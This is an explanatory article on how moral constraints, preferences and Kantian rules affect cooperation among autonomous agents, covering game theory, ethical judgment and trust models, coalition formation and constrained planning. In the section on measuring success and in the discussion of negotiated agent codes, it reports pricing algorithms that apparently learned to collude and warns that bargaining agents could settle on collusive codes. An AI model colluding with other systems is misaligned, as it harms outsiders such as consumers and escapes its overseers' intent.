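# Ethics-based cooperation among autonomous agents: how moral constraints change the outcome of joint tasks

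## What does it mean for agents to cooperate under moral constraints?

In ethics-based cooperation, autonomous agents work together on a task, and some or all of them refuse certain actions on ethical grounds. They may also choose their partners on those grounds. An autonomous agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. One recent kind is the language-model agent, in which a large language model chooses the actions and exchanges messages with other agents. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have all asked how ethical refusals affect a shared task. Their answers differ, partly because they have studied different kinds of task and defined success differently.

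Suppose three vehicles are delivering supplies to a hospital, and the quickest route crosses a market square full of pedestrians. One vehicle has a rule against driving where it would endanger bystanders, so when the dispatcher sends it across the square, it declines and takes the ring road. This rule is a moral constraint, which removes an action from an agent's options whatever the payoff. A refusal is when an agent declines to take such an action or to help another agent take it, for instance by scouting the square. If all three vehicles had the rule, they would have shared principles. The pedestrians are outsiders, people the task affects who are not among the cooperating agents.

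How much the refusal matters depends on details the story leaves open. The hospital may need every load or only most of them. The other vehicles may or may not have known about the rule when they planned. They may also belong to one owner or to competing firms, which changes the problem most.

### Kinds of joint task

Suppose first that the hospital owns the vehicles, and that two of them each carry half of a transfusion kit. Half a kit is useless, so the team's payoff depends on the later arrival:

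| | Second vehicle: square | Second vehicle: ring road |
|---|---|---|
| **First vehicle: square** | 10 | 6 |
| **First vehicle: ring road** | 6 | 6 |

Each cell holds a single number because both vehicles receive the same payoff. This makes them a common-payoff team, whose only problem is to act well together. One refusal lowers the team's payoff by 4. This loss is the price of morality, the difference in task value between the best policy and the best policy that satisfies the constraint. The refusal also leaves the other vehicle with no reason to cross the square, since arriving early with half a kit gains nothing. If the two had carried separate parcels, the willing vehicle would still have had a reason to cross.

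Agents have "the same payoff" in the strict sense only if they win or lose together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that two agents that both want a prize only one can win have symmetric goals but are rivals. People rarely meet the strict standard, because even players on the same team care who scores. Designers can meet it more easily with machines by giving several agents a single shared goal, and this is most likely when one owner deploys them on the same job.

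Now put the vehicles in the hands of rival firms. Each of two delivery robots finds at its depot a parcel from the other firm, addressed to its own district. It can carry the parcel (cooperate) or leave it behind (defect), and it must decide without knowing what the other robot will do. The first number in each cell is the first robot's payoff:

| | Second robot cooperates | Second robot defects |
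|---|---|---|
| **First robot cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First robot defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a story, told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, in which a prosecutor offers each of two suspects a lighter sentence for confessing against the other. If the other robot cooperates, a robot gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other robot defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in either case, and a robot can work this out from its own payoffs alone. Both robots therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have preferred the 3 they could each have had by cooperating.

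Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is stable, but its result is not necessarily good for anyone. If both robots defect, one that switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. In every other outcome, a cooperating robot can gain by defecting. Its payoff rises from 3 to 5 if the other robot cooperates, and from 0 to 1 if the other defects.

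A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. Agents can escape some of these dilemmas without any morals. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists binding contracts, repeated dealings, reputation, and a credible promise to cooperate if and only if the other side does. So when two agents cooperate in a dilemma, their cooperation alone is poor evidence that either holds a moral principle.

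The game also changes if either robot can decline the exchange, in which case both receive a safe payoff between 1 and 3, say 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the optional prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because either robot does better by leaving, and a self-interested robot takes part only if it expects the other to cooperate. Selfish agents therefore already have a reason to be selective about partners. A moral constraint on partners goes further, since it rules out some of them even when the exchange would benefit the agent.

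The remaining kind of task is the coordination game, which has several stable outcomes and in which each agent wants to match its action to the others'. The standard example is the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can settle for a hare alone. Dafoe and colleagues give it these payoffs:

| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter: stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
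| **First hunter: hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Hunting the stag together and settling for hares are both equilibria. Unlike a robot in the prisoner's dilemma, neither hunter is tempted to betray the other, but each has reason to doubt that the other will join in. With these numbers, the stag is worth trying for only if a hunter thinks the other is more than about 55 per cent likely to join in. Talk helps here, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because a hunter who announces "stag" and is believed then does best by hunting the stag.

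The categories overlap, because a common-payoff team can also face a coordination problem. An experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* paired two driving agents built on GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. The researchers trained one on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The agents agreed on the principle in the sense that both had learned to give way to the ambulance, but they lacked a common way of carrying it out.

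### Constraint, preference and Kantian rule

An agent can also treat a moral consideration as a moral preference, a motive such as altruism that a large enough payoff to the agent can outweigh. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tests both designs in a simulated rescue vehicle. The vehicle works alone, so the experiment isolates a constraint's effect on a single agent. On each of 1,000 random maps, the user ordered the vehicle to rescue one of five victims before a deadline, and entering a hazard zone broke a norm.

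The "utilitarian" version scored its options with a formula that added 100 points for each rescue and subtracted 100 for each death, with further deductions for hazard exposure and elapsed time. A rescue could therefore outweigh the penalty for crossing a hazard. The "deontic" version checked its next step against the alternatives and replaced any step into a hazard with one that avoided it. If no better step existed, the vehicle would have carried on, but it never entered a hazard zone in the experiments.

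An "amoral" version ran alongside these, following orders and ignoring the norm. When hazards cost no extra time, it completed the assigned rescue on every map, while the deontic version did so on 81.1 per cent of them. When a step into a hazard took six units of time instead of one, the amoral vehicle completed the rescue on 72.6 per cent of maps and the deontic one on 81.3 per cent. The amoral vehicle did worse here because its route had not taken the delays into account. A planner that counted the time properly would have gone round the hazards for practical reasons, so the result does not show that morality improves a good plan. Losing an option never raises the payoff for a single agent that already chooses as well as it can, but it can when there are other agents, because they may respond to the loss.

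A moral constraint and a strong preference can look the same to an observer. An agent that refuses to cross the square to save ten minutes may be following a rule, or it may think ten minutes is too small a gain to justify crossing. The observer can tell which only by seeing whether the agent still refuses when more is at stake.

A joint plan has to satisfy every agent's moral constraints. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) models an agent that can execute only actions whose consequences fit its values. It offers the intuition that, for two such agents to cooperate, everything that comes about in the intermediate and final states of their plans must be acceptable to both. Because this condition covers intermediate states, a good result does not excuse an unacceptable step on the way to it. Adding an agent that shares the group's principles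 rules out no further plans on ethical grounds, but one with different principles can shrink the set of plans open to the group.

Under the Kantian rule, an agent chooses the action it would want if everyone acted, or changed their action, in the same way. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2021) gives one way to formalize this. An ordinary player *i* judges an action *x* by its payoff given what the others actually do, while a Kantian player judges it by π<sub>i</sub>(x, x, …, x), the payoff it would get if all the others did *x* too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Kantian player compares a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, so it cooperates whatever it believes about its partner. This choice doesn't depend on altruism, because the player considers only its own payoff.

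The rule's link to Kant's moral philosophy is loose, as Istrate grants. He also reports Jon Elster's objection that the reasoning resembles magical thinking, because the agent acts as though its choice could cause the choices of others. Istrate replies that people do reason this way, so the consequences are worth knowing. Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality" leads to the same choice by a different argument, which is that reasoners who are alike will reach the same answer. That may be a reasonable prediction for two agents running on copies of one model, and it doesn't depend on morality.

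The three commitments can lead to different choices in the same situation. In the example of the two robots and their parcels, suppose the payoffs stay the same but both parcels contain a leaking solvent that would endanger the people living at the address. A robot might hold a constraint against delivering dangerous goods, have an altruistic preference that counts the other robot's payoff at half the weight of its own, or follow the Kantian rule.

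| | If the partner carries the parcel | If the partner leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Constraint against dangerous goods** | leaves it | leaves it |
| **Altruistic preference, weight one half** | leaves it | carries it |
| **Kantian rule** | carries it | carries it |

The altruist's row follows from simple sums. Facing a partner that cooperates, it values cooperating at 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and defecting at 5 + 0 = 5, so it defects. Facing a partner that defects, it values cooperating at 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 and defecting at 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so it cooperates. It ends up doing the opposite of whatever its partner does. (With a weight above two thirds it would cooperate in both cases.)

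Only the robot with the constraint protects the residents in every case, and it does so by declining to cooperate. The other two don't take the residents into account because the residents' payoffs are not in the table. A designer who wanted these robots to consider residents would have to build that in. Whether a constraint hinders or supports cooperation depends on which action it rules out. If the parcels were harmless and the robots had promised to carry them, a constraint against breaking promises would rule out defection.

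### What counts as success

Whether moral commitments help or hinder cooperation depends on how one measures cooperation. The measure can be whether the agents complete the task, their total payoff, how they divide it, or the effect on outsiders. A single refusal may improve one of these and worsen another.

Suppose the parcels are harmless, and only one of the robots has a constraint against leaving a parcel behind. Its partner is selfish and defects. Without the constraint, both robots would have defected, for a total payoff of 2. With it, the constrained robot gets 0 and its partner gets 5. The total more than doubles and one parcel arrives instead of none, but the constrained robot is worse off than it would have been without the constraint, and all of the gain goes to its partner.

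Even a lone agent can do more good while completing its assigned task less often. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also tested a vehicle that avoided hazards but would leave its route to pick up other victims. In runs without a time penalty, it completed the assigned rescue 50.7 per cent of the time, compared with 81.1 per cent for the deontic vehicle. But it saved an average of 1.361 people per run, while the deontic vehicle could save at most one because it went only for the assigned victim. The user who gave the order would therefore prefer the deontic vehicle, even though the victims as a group would not. A further version, which made detours only when it could still keep its commitment, matched the deontic vehicle on the assigned rescue and saved 1.540 people per run. Some of the conflict therefore came from how the agent planned its detours rather than from the norm.

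Outsiders are the easiest to overlook, because the usual definition of cooperation omits them. Dafoe and colleagues define cooperation by the joint welfare of those who cooperate, but point out that better cooperation among criminals, or among bidders who rig an auction, harms everyone else. Economists call secretive cooperation at others' expense collusion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites work by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose by 28 per cent, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had adapted to collude. A constraint against such pricing would have reduced the stations' joint payoff and benefited motorists, but an analyst who looked only at the stations would have recorded the constraint as a hindrance to cooperation.

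## How can an agent judge actions and partners by ethical principles?

The delivery vehicle that declined to cross the market square had a single rule, which determined what it did. An agent with several rules needs a way to choose an action when they conflict with each other or with its goals. If it also chooses partners on ethical grounds, it must judge other agents' actions by its principles, often without knowing their reasons. *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) proposed one procedure for both. An agent uses it to choose its own next action. To judge another agent, it runs the same procedure and compares the result with what that agent did.

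### From beliefs to a rightful action

The procedure builds on a common design for autonomous agents, in which the agent is a program with beliefs about its situation and desires that describe its goals. The agent uses its beliefs to work out which actions are possible and its desires to work out which are desirable.

The agent identifies moral actions in a separate step. It has a list that links values to conduct. For example, giving money to a poor agent supports generosity. It also has moral rules that label an action or a value in a given situation with a verdict such as "moral", "amoral" or "immoral". An action can count as moral even if the agent does not want to perform it or is unable to.

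In the last step, the agent reconciles what is possible, desirable and moral. An ethical principle in this model is a test that an action passes or fails depending on whether it is possible, desirable or moral. The agent ranks its principles and chooses the action that best satisfies this ranking, called the rightful action. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier distinguish ethical principles from moral rules because people often accept acts they consider immoral. For example, many people would let a starving orphan take an apple from a supermarket, even if they think stealing is bad.

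Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018), in *Ethics and autonomous agents*, a report from the French research project ETHICAA, illustrate this with an agent called Robin Hood. Its rules make it immoral to tax or rob the poor and moral to give to them. It desires to court Marian and to give to the poor. It has one ethical principle, which is that an action is rightful if and only if it is possible, the agent desires it, and at least one rule counts it as moral. Two actions are possible:

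| | Desired | Moral by some rule | Rightful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give to a poor peasant** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Court Marian** | yes | no | no |

Courting Marian breaks no rule, but this principle asks for a rule in the action's favour, and Robin Hood has no rule about courting.

Now remove the desire to give. Giving is still moral but no longer desired, and courting is still desired but not moral, so neither action qualifies. The same happens if Robin Hood fails to notice that the peasant is poor. Boissier and colleagues call this a dilemma. (They also write that courting becomes ethical if giving is impossible. That does not follow from the principle as they state it, since courting would still have no rule behind it.)

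Their remedy is to give the agent more than one principle. In the 2016 version of the example, Robin Hood wants to court Marian and rob the rich, and has no desire to give. His top principle requires an action to be possible, desired and moral, and none of the eleven available actions passes. The second principle accepts a possible, moral action as long as the agent has no desire against it. Only giving to Paul, the one poor agent, passes, so Robin Hood does that. The third principle accepts any desired action that no rule condemns, and both robbing Prince John and courting Marian pass it. If Robin Hood ranked this principle above the second, he would rob or court instead.

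A moral rule in this model is therefore a moral constraint only if every principle the agent might fall back on rejects immoral actions. The rule is only a default if any of those principles lets desire override it.

The procedure can also select a refusal. Cointe and colleagues adapt a case that the writer Benjamin Constant put to Kant. A man is hiding in an agent's house, and his pursuer asks where he is, intending to kill him and threatening the agent if it does not cooperate. The agent's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and it wants no trouble with the pursuer. It tests three answers against three principles, listed here from the most to the least preferred:

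| | Tell the truth | Lie | Refuse to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctrine of double effect** | passes | fails | passes |
| **Avoid what any rule forbids** | fails | fails | passes |
| **Do what some rule or desire supports** | passes | passes | passes |

The doctrine of double effect is an old test for acts with both good and bad effects. It requires, roughly, that the agent not intend the harm or use it as a means, and that the agent have a serious enough reason to allow it. Telling the truth and refusing rank equally on this test, but refusing ranks higher on the next one.

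The table's entries are debatable. Telling the truth would hand a man to his killer, and it is hard to see what serious reason could justify that. The agent would still choose refusal if telling the truth failed the test, but in a closer case its choice would depend on how the designer had coded the doctrine.

### Judging what other agents do

Suppose Little John gives money to Peter. Robin Hood believes Paul is poor and Peter is not, while Little John believes Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Whether Robin Hood approves depends on how much it knows about Little John.

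In a blind judgment, Robin Hood knows only what Little John did and relies on its own beliefs, rules and principles. The verdict is "unethical" because Robin Hood would not have given to Peter. In a partially informed judgment, Robin Hood uses some of Little John's beliefs, rules or principles in place of its own. If it uses Little John's beliefs about who is poor, the verdict changes to "ethical". A judge can also use the other agent's rules, as when someone judges a physician by the code of medical ethics. In a fully informed judgment, Robin Hood checks whether the action was consistent with Little John's own beliefs, rules and principles.

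Blind judgment can therefore reject a partner that has the right principles but different information. The judge also cannot tell from the verdict alone whether the two disagree about principles or about facts. The 2016 program is strict in another way too, because it passes an action only if it is among the judge's own rightful actions. Robin Hood has just one of these, so as judge he would condemn Little John for standing still. Judgment with full information has the opposite weakness, because an agent that steals will pass if its own rules favour theft.

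Even a long record of behaviour may not reveal an agent's rules. Boissier and colleagues introduce Friar Tuck, an agent that considers all stealing immoral, whereas Little John objects only to stealing from the poor. Tuck never breaks Little John's rule, so Little John may conclude that they share it and continue to trust Tuck. But when Little John robs a rich agent, Tuck sees a violation and no longer has the same reason to trust Little John, even though both have applied their own rules correctly.

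A single act is thin evidence, so Boissier and colleagues let an agent combine many observations into an image, which is a belief about how well another agent's behaviour conforms to a given ethics. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2020), in *Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems*, published this part of the model separately. The agent gives each observed action a weight, which may reflect how recent it is or how serious its consequences were, and computes:

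score = total weight of conforming actions ÷ total weight of all observed actions

The agent then converts the score into a word. In the project's demonstration, a score below 0.4 is "improper", a score of at least 0.4 but below 0.6 is "neutral", and a score of 0.6 or more is "congruent".

Suppose a trader has ten observed actions, of which the first seven conform and the last three do not. With equal weights, the score is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7, and the image is congruent. If each of the latest five actions instead counts three times as much as an earlier one, the five early actions, which all conform, contribute 5, and the two recent actions that conform contribute 6. The score is then (5 + 6) ÷ (5 + 15) = 0.55, and the image drops to neutral. If the three violations had come first, the same weights would have given (2 + 15) ÷ 20 = 0.85.

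Boissier and colleagues suggest weighting recent actions heavily to represent forgiveness. This does soften old offences, as in the last case, but it also makes recent ones count more. Elsewhere they illustrate "congruent" with a minimum of 0.75, which the trader would miss even with equal weights. Two judges with identical principles can therefore reach different verdicts on the same record if they use different weights or cut-offs.

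When an agent's image of another reaches a preset threshold, the agent forms a belief that it trusts the other. The trust can be general or limited to one set of rules. An agent might, for example, trust a trader's environmental record but not its honesty. Other moral rules can then refer to this belief. In one example from the ETHICAA report, responsible agents delegate tasks only to those they trust ethically. If an agent treats such a rule as binding, it has a moral constraint on its choice of partners. Recognising trustworthy partners also matters to the argument that restraint is rational only among agents who share it.

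### A simulated asset market

The project tried out these ideas in a simulated stock market, described in *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016). Agents place orders to buy or sell shares, and can cancel orders that have not yet gone through. An order book sorts the orders by price and matches them. If an agent offers thirteen shares and a buyer wants eight at that price, the buyer gets eight and the other five stay in the book.

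Some of the traders place random orders to imitate the noise of a real market, and the others are ethical agents. The ethical agents buy when the average price over the last 20 minutes is above the average over the last 40, and otherwise sell. If the price strays more than two standard deviations from its 20-minute average, they do the reverse. This strategy determines which actions are desirable, and the ethical judgment procedure decides which of those are rightful.

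The moral rules concern the environment. Trading shares in a company certified for responsible forestry is easy to judge, because it supports environmental reporting. Trading shares in a nuclear power company is harder to judge, because it supports the fight against climate change but conflicts with the promotion of renewable energy. Under the agent's rules, this trade is both moral and immoral, so the agent has to use its ranked principles to decide.

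After each trade, the agents receive a message and update their images of the traders involved. In the 2018 demonstration, Boissier and colleagues created three groups of ethical agents with different values and moral rules, and plotted the scores that one agent, the judge, gave the others over time. The scores of traders with the same ethics as the judge stayed at a similar level. The scores of traders assigned to generate activity in particular shares stayed at exactly 0 or 1, because in the judge's view either nothing they could do with those shares was moral or nothing was immoral. The remaining scores moved slowly towards a value that reflected each trader's behaviour.

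The scores of exactly 1 show a limit of the method. The model accounts only for whether behaviour conforms, not for intentions, so a program that trades at random can get a perfect score if it is assigned to the right company. That score is weak evidence of how the program would behave at another company.

The demonstration shows that agents can compute images from trades and turn them into trust. It does not measure whether ethical trust improves joint results, because the 2018 report includes no comparison with a market in which agents ignored each other's ethics. An order book is also poorly suited to testing for such an effect, since it matches orders by price and gives traders little say over whom they deal with.

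### Choosing partners as a coalition game

An agent can use trust to decide which partners it would accept, but those partners have preferences too. Boissier and colleagues use a hedonic game to study how groups form. In this game, each agent ranks the groups it could belong to, and the outcome is a partition, which assigns every agent to exactly one group (possibly a group of one). A partition is stable if no agent that wants to change groups is allowed to.

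The standard of stability determines when an agent may change groups. Under Nash stability, an agent leaves its group whenever it would prefer another existing group or being alone. Under individual stability, the members of the new group must also prefer having it. A stricter version also requires the consent of the members it leaves behind. Game theorists usually apply one standard to all agents, but Boissier and colleagues give each agent its own because they think the standards represent different characters. They interpret Nash stability as a kind of individualism and the need for everyone's consent as a kind of politeness. A partition of the agents into groups is "consensually stable" if it satisfies every agent by that agent's own standard.

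They give an example with three agents:

| Agent | Preferred groups, best first | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | with 2; alone; all three; with 3 | Nash stability |
| **2** | with 3; all three; with 1; alone | individual rationality: accepts any group at least as good as being alone |
| **3** | with 2; all three; alone; with 1 | Pareto-optimality: objects only if it would prefer another partition that makes nobody else worse off |

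Two partitions are consensually stable. In one, agents 2 and 3 work together and agent 1 is alone. In the other, agents 1 and 2 work together and agent 3 is alone, although agents 2 and 3 would both rather be with each other. Agent 2 stays because it prefers being with agent 1 to being alone, and agent 3 does not object because taking agent 2 away would hurt agent 1. If agent 2 applied Nash stability instead, it would leave to join agent 3, and only the first partition would be stable. An undemanding standard can thus keep a team together even when the agent applying it would prefer another team.

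To see how often such agreement is possible, Boissier and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each group size from three to seven agents, drawing both the preferences and the standards at random. The last three columns give the average number of stable partitions per game:

| Agents | Possible partitions | Each agent has its own standard | All use Nash stability | All use Pareto-optimality |
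|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1.199 | 0.343 | 2.949 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.547 | 0.219 | 6.869 |
| 5 | 52 | 2.193 | 0.158 | 18.35 |
| 6 | 203 | 3.14 | 0.095 | 54.126 |
| 7 | 877 | 6.053 | 0.054 | 171.896 |

With mixed standards, the average number of consensually stable partitions per game rises as the group grows, but these partitions are concentrated in fewer games. About 80 per cent of the three-agent games had at least one, compared with only about 40 per cent of the seven-agent games. The seven-agent games that had any averaged roughly fifteen each. Real agents may do better or worse than those in these games, since their preferences are unlikely to be random.

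Small concessions fix most of the failures. In a further version, agents also rank the standards, and an agent makes one concession when it accepts its second choice. The rule for choosing a partition first minimizes the largest concession, then the next largest, and so on. Among 10,000 random games with five agents, about 60 per cent needed no concession, 31 per cent needed one concession by one agent, and 7 per cent needed one concession from each of two agents.

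Stable partitions are also hard to compute. The number of possible partitions grows quickly, from 877 for seven agents to 115,975 for ten. Most of the standards are easy to check for a given partition, but Pareto-optimality is not. One better partition is enough to refute it, but confirming it may require ruling out all the others. Checking whether a partition is consensually stable is therefore coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every large case. Deciding whether any stable partition exists can be even harder. The problem is still hard (NP-complete) if no agent uses Pareto-optimality, but if every agent uses it, a stable partition always exists.

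In the virtue-based version, each agent's standard represents a value. Boissier and colleagues build the standards from conditions on a move, such as whether the move benefits the moving agent, the agents it joins or the agents it leaves.

- Liberty allows any move that harms neither the agents joined nor those left behind.
- Altruism favours a move by one agent that makes at least one other agent better off and no other agent worse off, whatever it does to the one that moves.
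- Hedonism favours a move that benefits the agent itself, those it joins and those it leaves. This follows the French writer Chamfort's maxim that one should enjoy and give enjoyment without harming anyone.

If all agents are hedonists in this sense, a stable partition always exists. Every move they would make leaves some agents better off and none worse off, and such improvements must run out.

Altruists have no such guarantee. Suppose agent 1 would rather work with agent 2, and agent 2 would rather work alone. If they are apart, agent 2 joins agent 1 to please it, but once they are together, agent 1 leaves to please agent 2. Their shared altruism makes both arrangements unstable.

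The same two agents cannot settle under liberty either, though this result depends more on the definition. The model assumes an agent will want to make every harmless move, even one that leaves it worse off, but agents do not usually leave just because they are free to.

### Agents that negotiate their principles

In all these models, the agents have their principles before they start working together. Boissier and colleagues call an agent's own principles its individual ethics, and the rules and principles that guide a group's joint actions its collective ethics. A group may write down its collective ethics, as when a team of emergency robots adopts a medical code, or develop them gradually as agents with similar principles keep choosing to work together.

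An agent's ethics can conflict with those of a group. In an example from Boissier and colleagues, the agents Robin Hood and Little John found the Merry Men to rob the rich. Friar Tuck opposes all stealing but considers joining because it shares the group's other rules. It could make an exception to its own rule, suspend its own ethics in favour of the group's, or take part only in what both allow, such as giving to the poor. The Sheriff of Nottingham may also think less of Tuck merely for joining. Boissier and colleagues raise these cases as open questions and do not resolve them in their models.

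Agents can bargain over the rules they follow. In *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* (2019), Nallur and Collier propose a tournament in which agents play many rounds of different games, for example 100 rounds of one game followed by 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The agents recognise each other from one game to the next and can simulate the consequences of their actions. Between games, an agent may propose a rule, which the others accept or reject. Agents follow the rules they have accepted, and over time only rules that benefit the agents survive. The code of conduct that most agents still hold at the end counts as the ethics of that society.

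Nallur and Collier defend this approach by arguing that designers cannot foresee every situation in which agents from different makers will meet. They draw on Hume's view that morality grows out of social life, and on the result that reciprocity can be stable when players expect to meet again and can easily monitor each other. They concede that agents might agree on a code that people would find unacceptable, and suggest screening out forbidden rules in advance.

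A rule survives by benefiting the agents that bargain, and outsiders take no part in the bargaining, so a code of collusion could survive unless the screening removed it. The proposal also assumes that agents will keep their agreements, but getting them to do so is much of the difficulty of cooperation in a social dilemma. Nallur and Collier describe the mechanism as work in progress and report no results, so there is no evidence yet about which codes would emerge.

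In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) would limit bargaining to a narrower range of choices. They use the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the limits that law and safety impose, and soft ethics, the choices that remain within those limits. Hard ethics works like a moral constraint, and soft ethics leaves room for moral preferences.

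Autili and colleagues give the example of a drone that monitors the environment. It must obey airspace rules whatever people prefer, but how closely it photographs an area is negotiable, because more frequent monitoring gives better data but disturbs wildlife and intrudes on people living nearby. The right balance may change with the season or the place, so they want the drone to gather people's preferences and renegotiate while it operates. Designers would specify in advance how it learns those preferences, detects conflicts between them and stays within the fixed limits.

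In principle, this gives outsiders a place in the bargaining, but someone has to decide who speaks for residents who do not take part. Autili and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. Another is that most existing automated negotiation methods use prices, whereas privacy and quiet for nesting birds have no common unit. The paper sets out a research agenda and offers no concrete solution. The researchers plan to design the negotiation mechanisms next and test them in simulations and case studies.

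## What does a refusal cost the task, and who gains from it?

An agent that refuses some actions can plan well or badly with those that remain. The delivery vehicle that will not cross the market square might take the ring road from the depot, or it might drive to the edge of the square and turn back. In the second case, poor planning causes part of the delay. The price of morality excludes delays caused by poor planning because it compares the best plan that respects a principle with the best plan overall.

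### Planning under a moral principle

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), built this comparison into a planning method. They describe the task as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions, the chance that an action in one state leads to another, and the reward for each step. A policy π picks an action for every state. Its value V<sup>π</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect, with later rewards counting for less. A moral principle ρ labels every policy as moral or immoral, and the agent then solves one problem:

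maximise V<sup>π</sup> over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)

The ethics is separate from the reward, so no payoff can outweigh a breach, and ρ acts as a moral constraint on whole policies. Svegliato and colleagues contrast this with an "ethical governor", a component that checks each action just before a robot performs it. A vehicle with a governor could take the square into account only on reaching it, while a vehicle that plans with the constraint does so at the depot.

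The price of morality, ψ, follows from solving the problem twice, with ρ and without it:

ψ = the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best policy and the value of the best moral policy

Because the measure is the largest difference in value across starting points, one badly affected starting point can determine the result even if the principle reduces value little elsewhere. In *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2020), a robot crossing a library has duties to keep quiet and to keep its distance from people. These duties make it take a longer path, with a loss of 12.7 units of value, or 15.2 per cent.

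Sometimes no policy satisfies the principle, and the system is then "unrealizable". Svegliato and colleagues describe this as a conflict between the ethics and completing the task, but under their formal definition a system is unrealizable only when even waiting breaks the principle. If the only road to the hospital is forbidden but the vehicle may wait at the depot forever, a moral policy exists, even though the supplies never arrive. The failure then appears as a very large loss in task value. When a system is unrealizable, they advise reconsidering its moral requirements or its model of the task.

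Svegliato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car making three trips across a city. The car could drive at the speed limit, 10 miles per hour above it or 10 below it, and met heavy pedestrian traffic on a road with probability 0.2. They gave it rules modelled loosely on three moral theories. Divine command theory became a list of forbidden states. The theory of prima facie duties, which holds that duties can conflict, became a limit on the total expected penalty for neglecting them. Virtue ethics became a requirement to do what an exemplary driver had done. The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the best unconstrained value:

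| Rule | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden: speeding** | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| **Forbidden: speeding, or driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic** | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| **Duties, tolerance 3** | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| **Duties, tolerance 6** | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| **Duties, tolerance 9** | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| **Copy cautious drivers** | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
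| **Copy cautious drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places** | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The unconstrained car speeds all the way, so much of the loss comes from obeying the speed limit. Slowing down for pedestrians as well adds between 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. A moral theory's effect on the task depends on which actions it rules out. The rows for the stricter list of forbidden states and for copying cautious drivers are identical, although the rules come from different moral theories, because both leave the car with the same best way to drive.

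The last row shows how much the price can depend on the job. Avoiding highways and crowded places as well adds little to the price on the third trip but more than quadruples it on the second. (The row does not quite fit the formal definition, under which the car may do anything that any exemplary driver did. More examples should then widen its choice and lower the price. The figures make sense if the car had to meet both descriptions at once.)

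Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program a moral requirement in two ways. The requirement was that the car commit at most one minor breach on average and never speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. When the experts stated this as a constraint, every resulting policy met it and was as fast as the requirement allowed. When they adjusted the car's rewards instead, most policies were either too slow or broke the requirement, and the work took an average of 45 minutes, compared with 24 for the constraint. The sample was small, and a requirement worded as a limit suits a method based on limits. Still, the result illustrates why moral preferences are difficult to use in practice, since a designer has to guess the weight that will produce the intended behaviour.

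### Counting the other people on the road

A list of forbidden states protects other people only if the designer thought of them. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) extends the method so that the agent can represent those people directly. The moral community is the set of agents whose welfare counts in the decision. For each member, the planner can model the states that member might be in, how good each state is for the member, and how the planner's actions change the member's state.

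Their example is a car with the right of way where two lanes merge into one. At each step it can let a car from the other lane in or keep going. Every car loses one point for each time step it spends waiting, and a car with no moral principle always keeps going. Nashed and colleagues compared three principles, each with a tolerance that says how far the car may fall short:

- Act utilitarianism requires an action whose total value for all members is within the tolerance of the highest total possible.
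- The Golden Rule, as they define it, forbids any action that lowers any one member's expected value by more than the tolerance.
- The veil of ignorance, after John Rawls, requires that the car's prospects differ from those of any other car in the same position by no more than the tolerance, ignoring facts such as who has the right of way.

The utilitarian car always gave way at tolerances below 1.8, in some states between 1.8 and 3.8, and never above 3.8. Under the Golden Rule, the car gave way in some states at tolerances below 0.48 and never at higher ones. Under the veil of ignorance, no policy was allowed below a threshold that ranged from 1.50 to 1.78, depending on which facts the car had to ignore. Above that threshold, the car kept going.

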